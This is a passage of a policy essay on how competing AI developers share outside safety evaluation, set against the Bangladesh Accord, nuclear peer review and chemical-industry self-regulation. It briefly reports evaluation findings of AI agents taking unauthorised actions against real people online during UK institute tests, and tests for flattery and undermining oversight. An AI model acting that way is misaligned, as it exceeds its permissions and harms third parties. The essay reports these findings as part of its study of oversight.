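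There is also little common protocol that a reluctant company could have blocked. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that researchers have not yet settled on a way to measure whether AI systems, as they grow more capable, might work against human control. She adds that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify. If she is right, it would be difficult to compare four companies even if all of them were eager to take part.

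The assessment of Anthropic shows another way competitors can limit openness. Over about 11 weeks, METR examined internal data and interviewed staff to find out whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR could not give more detailed estimates because of Anthropic's redactions.

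Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them might give others a roadmap for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. The public thus learned less because Anthropic's rivals could read the report, even though the rivals themselves had not refused anything.

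A joint report might ease this problem by hiding which company each piece of information came from. If an evaluator publishes only the average speed-up at four companies, a company that knows its own figure can work out the average of the other three, but not any single company's figure. With only two companies, each could work out the other's. So a larger pool can make disclosure safer for a secretive member, but the public learns less about each company. Pooling doesn't help when the secret is a research method, because the method might be valuable to a rival regardless of who invented it.

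### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

Six months before the METR pilot, OpenAI and Anthropic tried a joint assessment without an outside evaluator. In August 2025 they published in parallel the results of tests each had run on the other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each gave the other access through its API, the interface that outside programmers use, and relaxed some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

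The exchange covered only models that were already available to customers, and neither company shared its training methods with the other. OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August, after the tests, so the published results did not cover its newest model.

Anthropic and OpenAI each used tests they had developed for their own models, rather than agreeing on a common protocol. Anthropic concentrated on behaviour such as flattering users, helping with misuse and undermining oversight. OpenAI concentrated on questions such as whether models obey the right instructions or make things up. OpenAI explained that it had not aimed for an exact like-for-like comparison, because each company knew its own models much better than its rival's. Using separate tests let the companies avoid a long negotiation over methods, but it also prevented readers from ranking the two companies from the results.

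Either company can end a two-company exchange by leaving. Each may also be unwilling to reveal more than the other does, in which case the more cautious company determines how much both reveal. That may be why neither offered unreleased models, but the companies did not publish their negotiations, and both had obvious reasons to keep such models from a competitor anyway.

On 1 August, before the results of the joint tests came out, *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, told *TechCrunch* that the dispute had nothing to do with the joint tests. The joint testing survived because the companies treated safety testing as a separate service that they could opt in to independently of others.

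Zaremba also hoped that other companies would follow. No other developers seem to have published a similar exchange since, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have repeated theirs. The number of tests may be one practical reason. If every company tests every other, *n* companies must do *n*(*n* − 1) assessments, which is 2 for two companies, 12 for four and 30 for six. A common evaluator needs to do only one per company. When Google and Meta joined OpenAI and Anthropic in an assessment, they did so through METR.

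The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic went ahead without Google and Meta. Their absence limited what the public learned about the industry, but the two participants could still learn just as much about each other.

### Government testing as a shared service

A government institute avoids much of the awkwardness of rivals inspecting each other because it has no competing model to sell. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of CAISI, signed separate agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that provided for access to major new models before and after public release. Later that year, the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, each before its release.

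CAISI extended these arrangements to Google, Microsoft and xAI in 2026. If the US institute had insisted on starting with all five developers, Anthropic and OpenAI would have waited more than a year for the other three. Because it began with two, the others' later entry delayed only the testing of their own models under these agreements. Meta was in neither group.

The same sequence could mean that the first two agreements encouraged the other three. A developer may find it easier to sign once it sees that testing did no great harm to its competitors. But by 2026 AI models had also become far more capable and the government had become more interested in testing them, so the later companies might have signed anyway.

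The British experience shows more clearly how developers can hold back within a voluntary scheme. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading companies supported the idea of government testing before release. *Politico* reported in April 2024 that most of them had still not given the UK institute their models in advance. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, objected that companies could not meet different requirements in every country and said Meta's main relationship was with the US institute.

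Clegg's objection has some merit, since a company that has to satisfy two governments may sensibly want them to agree on one set of tests first. But a company can also insist on a common protocol as a polite way of declining, and outsiders will find it hard to tell the two motives apart. The joint tests of late 2024 suggest that the two institutes could share the work without first agreeing on a protocol for every developer.

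A developer can also take part late. Google confirmed to *Time* in 2025 that it had given the UK institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the model's release that March. This determined when the institute could test Google's own model, but there is no evidence that it delayed the institute's work on other companies' models or led OpenAI or Anthropic to offer access later.

By August 2026 the UK institute was reporting on models from two rival developers together. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* describes an evaluation in which agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorised actions online. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and was testing them with reduced safeguards. In 10 of 122 cybersecurity tests, the agents acted without permission against real people or organisations, according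 to TVN24's *AI wymknęła się spod kontroli. Nowy incydent*. Most of the incidents involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the rest involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

These counts alone do not establish that Mythos 5 is the more dangerous model. A fair comparison would require the number of tests for each model and some assurance that both had the same tools, instructions and safeguards. If one company had supplied its model with more safeguards switched off, that cooperation would have made its model look worse. A reluctant company could therefore spoil a comparison without leaving the scheme, by supplying its model in a different form from its rival's.

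Both companies acknowledged the incidents. Anthropic pointed out that the institute had tested the models under deliberately permissive conditions and said it was running its own investigation. OpenAI called on the industry to strengthen its shared practices for running high-risk evaluations safely. Neither is reported to have withdrawn from testing.

A government institute that depends on voluntary access might become cautious about what it publishes. If one developer threatens to leave after a harsh report, the institute may soften its next reports on every developer, since it cannot easily justify different standards for different companies. METR and Redwood admitted to a mild version of this concern in their report on the Hugging Face attack, but there is no public evidence that a government institute has done the same.

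The simplest answer would be to require developers to take part. On the day the UK institute published its findings, the White House was discussing new rules with leading AI companies under which the government would assess the most advanced models before release. Under the agreements described here, however, a developer may still decline to sign, withhold a model or stop taking part.

### Common practices at the Frontier Model Forum

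Developers have also tried to agree on how outside assessments should work. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum supports outside research through its AI Safety Fund. Its guidance on third-party assessments describes practices that members can use, but does not require them to commission an assessment, give a particular evaluator access or appear in a common report.

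The least ambitious member could easily influence this sort of document. An industry body is unlikely to publish guidance that one of its six main members strongly opposes, and a company that objects to a firm rule can often have it made optional. This may well be why the guidance is loosely worded, but it could also be because the methods are new, as the Forum emphasises. There is no public record of drafts that would show whether any member asked for weaker wording.

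The guidance doesn't prevent members from doing more, and Anthropic's October agreement with METR goes well beyond anything the Forum's members have jointly promised. A weak text would do more damage if a regulator or customer accepted it as proof of good practice, because companies that had planned to do more might then see little reason to pay for the extra work.

The Forum has achieved firmer cooperation on sharing information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier AI. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to do so. A warning from one member is just as useful if another member shares nothing, so a reluctant participant does less damage to this arrangement than to a common standard. As with most voluntary sharing, a weakness is that outsiders cannot easily tell what a member has withheld.

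### The 2023 proposal for an international consortium

Gruetzemacher, Chan, Frazier and colleagues proposed a more ambitious arrangement than any of these in October 2023. Their paper, *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, called for a single organisation of AI developers and outside evaluators from different countries. They thought the existing system had too few kinds of evaluator, divided the work badly and gave people the wrong incentives. A consortium could assign evaluations so that several teams didn't test for one danger while nobody tested for another.

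They also wanted it to help manage responsible scaling policies, in which a developer promises stronger safeguards as its models become more capable, and to coordinate a response when an evaluation revealed a serious risk. Coordinating a response would have given a reluctant member far more power than it has in METR's pilot or in government testing, where one developer can be tested even if another refuses. If several developers will restrict a dangerous kind of model only if all of them do, a single refusal can free the others from that commitment.

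The proposal recommended that its supporters gather feedback, do more research, hold workshops, revise the plan and find funding before creating the consortium. It did not itself set up an organisation with fixed voting rules, and no such consortium appears to have followed. Developers have the Frontier Model Forum, evaluators have the AI Evaluator Forum, and government institutes have the network now called NAAIMES. Each can publish advice for its own members, but none can commit developers and evaluators to a joint assessment.

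## Binding agreements between competitors in other industries

METR's pilot had no reported penalty for withholding information or declining to take part again. Competitors in other industries have sometimes accepted stricter rules. After 2013, clothing brands that bought from Bangladesh signed a contract that trade unions could enforce against them. Since soon after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American nuclear operators have let their peers inspect them, and a regulator also oversees them. American chemical companies adopted a common safety code in 1989 but had almost no means of enforcing it.

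Each of these agreements followed a disaster, and the disasters may have made companies unusually willing to accept controls. The nearest equivalent for AI developers is the Hugging Face attack, in which nobody died.

### The Bangladesh Accord

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing 1,134 people and injuring thousands. Afterward, 40 brands and retailers signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety with two global union federations and eight Bangladeshi unions. By July 2015 it had 220 corporate members, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*.

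The members competed for shoppers but often bought from the same factories, so it made sense to share inspectors. IndustriALL, one of the two global federations, puts the Accord's staff in Bangladesh at more than 200, including 87 structural, electrical and fire safety engineers. The companies paid for them. According to a summary from the Retail Council of Canada (2018), each company contributed its "equitable share", up to $500,000 a year. The Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights* (2013) describes an earlier version of the agreement, in which the fee rose with the size of the firm, under the same cap. Unequal fees help prevent the kind of collapse in the five-member example, where equal shares drove out the members that gained least.

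The Accord required brands to make their suppliers carry out repairs by fixed deadlines, and to agree prices or other terms that made the repairs affordable. Brands also had to stop buying from factories that refused. The Accord published its inspection reports, so a brand could not hide a bad report on its supplier.

Partners for Dignity and Rights' *Accord on Fire and Building* (2020) describes a steering committee of three company representatives, three union representatives and a neutral chair appointed by the International Labour Organization. Under the text that Retail Week published, the committee decided disputes by majority vote within 21 days. Either side could then appeal to binding arbitration, and a court in the company's home country could enforce the result. The companies could not block a decision if the unions and the chair agreed, so no single reluctant brand could veto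 one.

The unions took two brands to arbitration in 2016. IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration* explains that the cases were about whether the brands had enforced the repair deadlines and made the repairs affordable for their suppliers. Both brands settled. One agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories, roughly $13,000 per factory, plus $300,000 to a fund for supporting workers, IndustriALL reports.

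*International brand to pay $2.3 million to fix safety hazards* (2018), by the campaign group Maquila Solidarity Network, claims that this settlement confirmed the brand's failures. But the tribunal closed both cases without ruling on them, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018), and the brands' names are still secret. The threat of a ruling was evidently enough to make two companies pay, but nobody has tested whether a national court would have enforced such a ruling.

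By January 2018, the Accord had inspected more than 1,800 factories and found 118,500 hazards, and it counted 83% of them as corrected. Two months later, according to *Binding Power* (Anner, 2018), inspectors had found 131,953 violations at the 1,621 factories then in the scheme and verified that 97,235, or 74%, had been corrected. This rate is probably lower because it includes problems that inspectors found on later visits. The Accord had also dropped 96 factories, which could no longer sell to any of its members.

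When the first agreement's term ended in May 2018, each company could decide whether to sign the follow-up agreement. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *More than 100 brands sign 2018 Transition Accord in Bangladesh* reports that 101 had signed before it took effect, covering more than 1,200 factories. Just Style, a trade publication, reported that a group of investors was urging the rest to sign. The Garment Supply Chain Governance Project's *Interim Report* (2019) counts more than 180 signatories, though this may include brands that signed only the first agreement.

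The scheme has been renewed several times, and a local body, the RMG Sustainability Council, now runs the inspections. The International Accord's *Over 100 brands sign the Bangladesh Safety Agreement* reports that 102 brands had signed the current version. But a company that regrets its promise can leave at each renewal without breaking it.

### The Alliance

Walmart, Gap and other North American companies set up a separate scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which almost 30 companies signed. Like the Accord, it lasted five years and inspected factories, and its members agreed to stop buying from those that refused repairs, according to NYU's *Five Years After Rana Plaza*. The main difference was that the global unions had signed the Accord and could enforce it by taking its members to arbitration, but they had no such contract with the Alliance's members.

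The Alliance closed in December 2018. According to its final results, relayed in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* (2018), its factories had corrected 93% of their faults, 428 factories had finished all repairs, and the Alliance had dropped 178 for lack of progress. UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, reported that most of the Alliance's members planned to continue monitoring together through a local organisation.

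| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate members | 40 at first, 220 by July 2015 | Almost 30 |
| Factories | More than 1,800 inspected | At least 606 (428 finished, 178 dropped) |
| Faults corrected | 83% in January 2018 | 93% in December 2018 |
| Factories dropped | 96 by March 2018 | 178 by December 2018 |
| Arbitration by the global unions | Two cases, both settled | Not available |
| End of first term | Follow-up agreement, with 101 early signatories | Closed, with most members planning local monitoring |

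On these figures, the scheme that unions couldn't enforce had the better repair rate. But it had almost a year longer to finish, and Just Style noted that some of its factories also supplied Accord members and carried out their repairs under the Accord.

The Alliance also dropped a larger share of its factories, perhaps as many as 29%, against about 6% at the Accord. Dropping the worst factories raises the repair rate of those that remain. Suppose the Alliance dropped a quarter of its factories when they had corrected 40% of their faults, and the rest went on to correct 93%. If every factory started with the same number of faults, the rate for all of them would be

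0.75 × 93% + 0.25 × 40% ≈ 80%.

The figures therefore don't show which scheme made factories safer, but they suggest that buyers can get suppliers to make many repairs without giving unions a right to sue.

The least willing brands did not set the Accord's terms, because companies that preferred a different arrangement had one and the Accord could begin with 40 members and grow. Once it had 220 members, it could lose a few without much harm. If a pool of six AI developers lost one, it might lose access to the most capable model in the world.

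A more basic difference from AI evaluation is that the brands shared inspections of their suppliers' buildings, whereas AI developers would be opening their own companies to inspection. A supplier's fire doors are not a trade secret, and engineers broadly agree on what a safe building requires. An arbitrator can find out whether a factory installed fire doors by the deadline, or whether a developer gave an evaluator 20 days and the promised access. But an arbitrator would struggle to rule on whether the evaluation was good enough while experts disagree about the methods.

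### Nuclear operators inspect one another

American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident. They had a shared reputation to protect, and they also had money at stake in one another's plants. Jack Devanney, a blogger on nuclear power, points out that the plants in effect insured one another under the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear liability.

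INPO sets performance objectives, which its members commit to meeting, and sends teams of experienced operators to review each plant. If a team finds a large enough gap, it writes up an "area for improvement". INPO also monitors plants between visits. The American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) describes a platform that lets stations compare their own reactors with one another and companies compare their plants with the rest of the industry.

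INPO also rates plants and privately shows the ratings to the industry's chief executives. An executive whose plant has a poor rating must face peers who know that an accident there could badly hurt their own companies. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) quotes Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, as saying that the chief executives' involvement is "the key to the success of INPO".

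INPO membership is voluntary in theory, but Devanney claims in *Why is INPO far more effective* that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. If he is right, an operator that dislikes the inspections can't simply leave, which would make INPO unlike a pledge that a company can drop.

INPO also draws power from the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Joseph Rees, a political scientist who studied INPO in depth, called the NRC a "gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then carried out its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

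Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), judged the nuclear industry's self-regulation a surprising success. American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% of the time in the three years before 2010. This measures reliability more directly than safety, and the regulator's rules may have contributed as much to the improvement as INPO did. Claims Journal attributes INPO's success to executives and peer review rather than federal authority. The fact that INPO has rarely called in the regulator is weak evidence for this, because the threat of doing so can be enough to make companies comply.

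INPO has 27 members, according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, which makes it closer in size to a pool of AI developers than the Accord is. But King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, note that regulation reduced competition among nuclear operators. An operator could show a rival's engineers how it ran its plant without losing many customers. If OpenAI's engineers inspected Anthropic's training methods, they might learn how to build a better competing model.

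INPO's confidentiality would address only part of this problem, because it keeps a plant's weaknesses from the public but not from other operators, and AI developers worry most about their competitors. An AI version would probably need outside inspectors and less detailed reports to rival executives. It would also need better measures of performance than AI safety has now. Nuclear operators can count events and track how each component performs, but there is no agreed way to measure how close a model came to escaping human control.

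### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's scheme began after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade association, responded in 1989 by requiring its members to adopt a programme called Responsible Care.

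The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but no common targets. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but specified no amount. Members assessed their own progress each year, and each company's chief executive signed the result. According to an association publication, companies "move at the pace that's right for them". The association could expel members but had never done so, partly because competition law restricts how rivals may punish one another.

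King and Lenox tested whether members nevertheless improved. They used data from 1987 to 1996 from the Toxic Release Inventory, to which American factories must report their emissions. Their sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

They first weighted each chemical by its danger, so that one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size in a given part of the industry would normally emit that year. A plant's score was

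relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions.

A plant that emitted 130 weighted units when 100 were expected had a score of +30 before standardisation. King and Lenox averaged each firm's plant scores and compared how fast members' and non-members' scores fell, allowing for differences such as size and how well known the firm was.

Members improved more slowly than non-members. They also tended to be larger and better known, and to pollute more than was typical for their part of the industry. Total weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but after 1990 the rate of improvement rose only among non-members.

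King and Lenox were cautious about blaming the programme. When they compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That method can detect an effect only from the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members might also have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier at the start. The results are stronger evidence that Responsible Care didn't speed up its members' improvement than that it slowed it down.

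The programme may have worked as a "smoke screen" that made clean and dirty companies look alike. That would give clean companies less credit for their efforts and put less pressure on dirty ones. This is close to the weaker form of the hypothesis, in which a willing member does less because of an unwilling one. But King and Lenox found no sign of clean companies leaving to escape the dirtier members' reputation, and they did not test whether clean members cut their efforts because of the dirtier ones.

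A weak private scheme can also reduce outside scrutiny. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members had fewer planned government inspections than non-members, and that their inspections may have been more lenient. A government could similarly pay less attention to an AI developer because the developer had signed a pledge.

Responsible Care may have done better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about three serious accidents a year per 100 member plants, a fall of 69%. The estimate depends on a model of how many accidents member plants would have had without the programme, and it is significant only at the 10% level. Member plants had more accidents than other plants, 1.59 a year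 per 100 compared with 1.12.

Chief executives from leading firms pressed the laggards at regional meetings, much as at INPO. If the effect is real, this pressure seems to have reduced accidents but not pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point out that an accident costs the company itself money, through liability and insurance, while many of the pollutants were unregulated and expensive to reduce. Peer pressure on AI developers might likewise work better against failures that embarrass the developer than against those that mainly harm other people.

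### Certification after 2005

The association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, later replaced self-assessment with outside audits. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King partly credits his research with Lenox for the change. Another reason was that laws and regulations covered 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988, so membership no longer did much to distinguish a company.

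*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) describes the new certification system. Every member had to let independent, accredited firms audit its headquarters and plants by the end of 2007, and then renew its certificate every three years. Auditors checked whether each company had a system for setting and pursuing safety and environmental goals, but did not require any particular level of emissions.

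Vidovic and colleagues estimated the effect of certification by comparing the change in emissions at members' plants with the change at other plants over the same years. If members' emissions fell from 100 to 80 and other plants' fell from 60 to 40, the estimated effect would be zero because both fell by 20, even though members got cleaner after certification. They found something like this in their early draft. The published version (2019), which covers 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, found no statistically discernible effect on emissions.

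Accidents did not clearly fall either. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison of 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on how often accidents happened or how bad they were. Because accidents are rare, the study could have missed a modest improvement.

King was more optimistic in the Tuck article, which predates these studies. He wrote that the reforms seemed to have had a positive effect and that members were now more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. But the later studies are a better test of certification itself, because they compare several years before and after it became mandatory.

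These results suggest that AI audits should check more than whether a developer has a safety process. An auditor might confirm that a company has a committee to review dangerous capabilities without learning whether its models are any safer. In the chemical industry, researchers could detect the lack of improvement because the law required both members and non-members to report their emissions. AI developers publish no comparable figures, so a pledge could fail in the same way and no one could show it.

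### What makes a private commitment bind

Suppose that keeping a commitment costs a company *c*. If it neglects the commitment, somebody finds out with probability *d* and then acts on it with probability *e*, in which case the company loses *F*. Leaving the scheme would cost it *L*. A company that cares only about these costs keeps its commitment if

*c* < *d* × *e* × *F* and *c* < *L*.

Suppose a commitment costs a company $1 million to keep and carries a $10 million penalty for breaking it. If auditors raise the chance of detection from 20% to 80% but nobody ever imposes the penalty, the expected loss from breaking it is still zero. If somebody imposes the penalty for half of detected violations, the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.5 × $10 million = $4 million, and the company will comply. But if the company can leave the agreement for $500,000, it will do so because leaving costs less than complying.

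| Arrangement | Who checks | Who can act | What the offender may lose | Cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accord, for brands | Shared inspectors | Unions, through arbitration | $2.3 million in one settlement | Breach of contract during the term, little at renewal |
| Accord and Alliance, for factories | Shared inspectors | Buyers | Orders from every member | The same orders |
| INPO | Peers | Other executives, with the regulator behind them | Standing among peers, or the right to operate | Insurance, if Devanney is right |
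| Responsible Care before 2005 | The company itself | The association, which had expelled nobody | Membership | Membership |
| Responsible Care after 2005 | Accredited auditors | The association | Certification or membership | Membership |

Responsible Care's history suggests that better checking is not enough. Certification made it more likely that somebody would notice a badly run company, but had no measurable effect on emissions or accidents. The association did design a system for disciplining members, according to King, so the chance of a penalty was perhaps no longer zero. The auditors were also checking the wrong thing if the aim was to reduce pollution. (Who chooses and pays the auditor can matter too, as an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, found.)

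The size of the penalty doesn't explain much about the Accord. Unions brought cases against two of about 220 companies in five years. If each settlement cost $2.3 million, the average was about $21,000 per member, far below the maximum annual fee. A brand in clear breach faced a greater risk than the average member, but even the two that settled avoided public embarrassment because their names stayed secret.

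Factories more plausibly made the repairs because they stood to lose their customers. They faced this threat under both the Accord and the Alliance, and both reported high repair rates. An individual brand could have made the same threat, but a factory might have replaced one lost customer more easily than 30 or 200. The unions' right to sue may have mattered mainly for holding brands to their own commitments, including paying enough for the repairs.

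Large customers could put similar pressure on AI developers by refusing to buy any model that had not had a full outside evaluation. But a bank or government department that refuses a leading AI model has only a few alternatives, whereas a clothing brand that drops one factory can choose from hundreds of others. The customer's competitors may also keep using the model it refused. The threat would probably work best if many customers made it together, or if the least willing developer's model was not much better than its rivals'.

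Insurers could do what Devanney thinks they do for INPO only if AI developers could not operate without insurance. Insurers would also need to estimate accident risk well enough to know which evaluations to require. Nuclear insurers can draw on decades of operating records, while AI developers change their models every few months.

Someone outside the industry also has to be willing to act. Competitors are poor enforcers because competition law limits what they can do, and each may hesitate to punish a breach that it might commit itself. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders". The Accord's unions fitted this description well because they represented the workers inside the buildings and didn't depend on the brands for their existence. Evaluators know more about AI developers than almost any other outsider, but they need the developers' permission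 to do their work, so they might hesitate to take a developer to arbitration.

A contract could give enforcement rights to a party less dependent on the developers, such as a large customer or an insurer. It could then prevent a developer from cutting an evaluator's access as soon as a rival offered less. Unlike a legal duty to be audited, it would not bind a developer that refused to sign.

Enforcement could make a reluctant developer offer less at the start. A developer that would voluntarily give evaluators 10 days might promise only 5 in a five-year contract, to be sure of never breaking it. If all the developers had to sign identical terms, evaluators would get only 5 days from each of them. The Accord avoided this problem because it could begin without Walmart's or Gap's signature.

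## From common pledges to legal audit duties

Clothing brands and chemical companies could stay out of their industries' common rules, or leave later. AI developers have had the same freedom under their joint pledges since 2023, and these pledges commit them to much less outside evaluation than the most willing developers have offered on their own. A legal duty applies whether or not a developer agrees to it. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year, although a reluctant developer will still have a good deal of influence over what the auditor checks.

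### Wording that everyone would sign

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, many of which had also made the White House commitments, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

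Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, summarise the 2023 commitments, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the clauses of the Accord. All three texts mention outside evaluation, but they give the outsider different work:

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House Accord, 2026 |
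|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' task | Red-team new models for listed risks | Produce results that companies consider in their risk assessments | Assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended |
| Main qualification | Applies only to models above a stated level of capability | "As appropriate" | None, but an "auditor or evaluator" will do |
| Reporting | Companies publish their safety evaluations | Companies explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part | Evaluators report to a committee of the company's board |
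| Minimum time or access | None | None | None |

The 2026 clause is in some ways the strongest. It omits the qualifier "as appropriate" and calls for outsiders to assess a company's controls, which evaluators have rarely examined. But it does not call for them to test the models. A developer could satisfy it by giving one evaluator a few days and a short list of documents, and would not have to publish the result.

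At least two of the signatories were willing to promise more than the Accord does. Seventeen days earlier, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had offered evaluators access like an employee's, which the Accord does not include. If the two of them had written the text alone, it would presumably have been more demanding.

This doesn't prove that a reluctant company weakened the statement. The White House may also have wanted a light text, since Crowell & Moring report that the president described the approach as corporate "self-policing". No drafts are public, and a one-page statement has little room for detail even if the signatories are keen.

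Adding members does not always weaken a pledge. The July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market, so a developer that stayed just behind the leaders would never have had to do anything. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House broadened the scope to cover any model more powerful than a company's own best model.

The Accord also left the harder decisions for later. It names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, but the companies are to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. If they decide by consensus, the least willing company could have more influence over the standards than it had over the Accord's original text, but that company could not stop Anthropic from giving METR more access than the standards require.

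### Whether companies kept the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company used outside red teams, and looked for public evidence that each company met each indicator. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

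The average score was 53.3%, or 16 of the 30 indicators. OpenAI scored highest with 25 indicators (83.3%), followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest with four (13.3%). The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%.

The results were worse on matters related to outside evaluation. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had red-teamed their models for all the risks listed in the commitments. They were also the only companies to get credit for sharing non-public information with the government, because each had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test its models. Companies scored an average of 34.4% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and eight scored zero.

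The companies' scores ranged over 70 percentage points. They should have been close together if the least willing member had set the pace for what companies did. A common text that asks for little seems to have left OpenAI and Anthropic free to do much more than Apple, but it evidently didn't bring Apple up to their level.

These scores measure only public evidence, so a company that did the work without disclosing it got no credit. That is a serious limit, because only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting. Companies have good reason to keep quiet about how they protect model weights (the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of the model), and eleven companies scored zero on protecting them. The paper gives the average score for weight protection as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its main text. The lower figure fits the individual scores, because three companies met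 two of the three indicators and two others can have met only one each, which makes 8 out of a possible 48.

Some of the scoring was also generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking audio and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. All 16 companies got a point for having a forum in which to share information because they belonged to the same government consortium, whether or not they shared anything there. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company did something else that undermined it.

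The bigger problem is that the study has no baseline. OpenAI might have scored 83% without signing. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, the pledge reflected differences in willingness but didn't change them. They recommend more precise commitments and a public report from each company, perhaps six months after signing, on what it has done. The published clauses of the 2026 Accord do not provide for such a report.

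Wang and colleagues describe an earlier check in which *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories what they had done after a year. Six replied. The magazine found progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less evidence of progress on information sharing and public reporting.

### A pause that depends on rivals

Companies can also weaken promises that they made alone. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules, Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

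If every leading developer adopted the same condition, only a developer that was clearly ahead would ever have to pause. If two were tied for the lead, neither would have to, and each could truthfully say that it would have stopped if the other had been further behind.

This is probably the clearest case in AI so far of a willing developer committing to less because of its rivals, which is the weaker version of the hypothesis. But it concerns the pace of AI development, not of evaluation. In the same year, Anthropic let METR review its risk reports and then gave METR's staff company laptops. A developer can evidently accept more outside evaluation even as it becomes less willing to stop development.

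The old promise may also have been worth less than it appeared. If Anthropic would have abandoned it the first time a rival caught up, outsiders are better off knowing that in advance. But a conditional promise is harder to check, because an outsider would have to judge both the safeguards and the size of the lead, and the company has the best information on each.

### The European code, chapter by chapter

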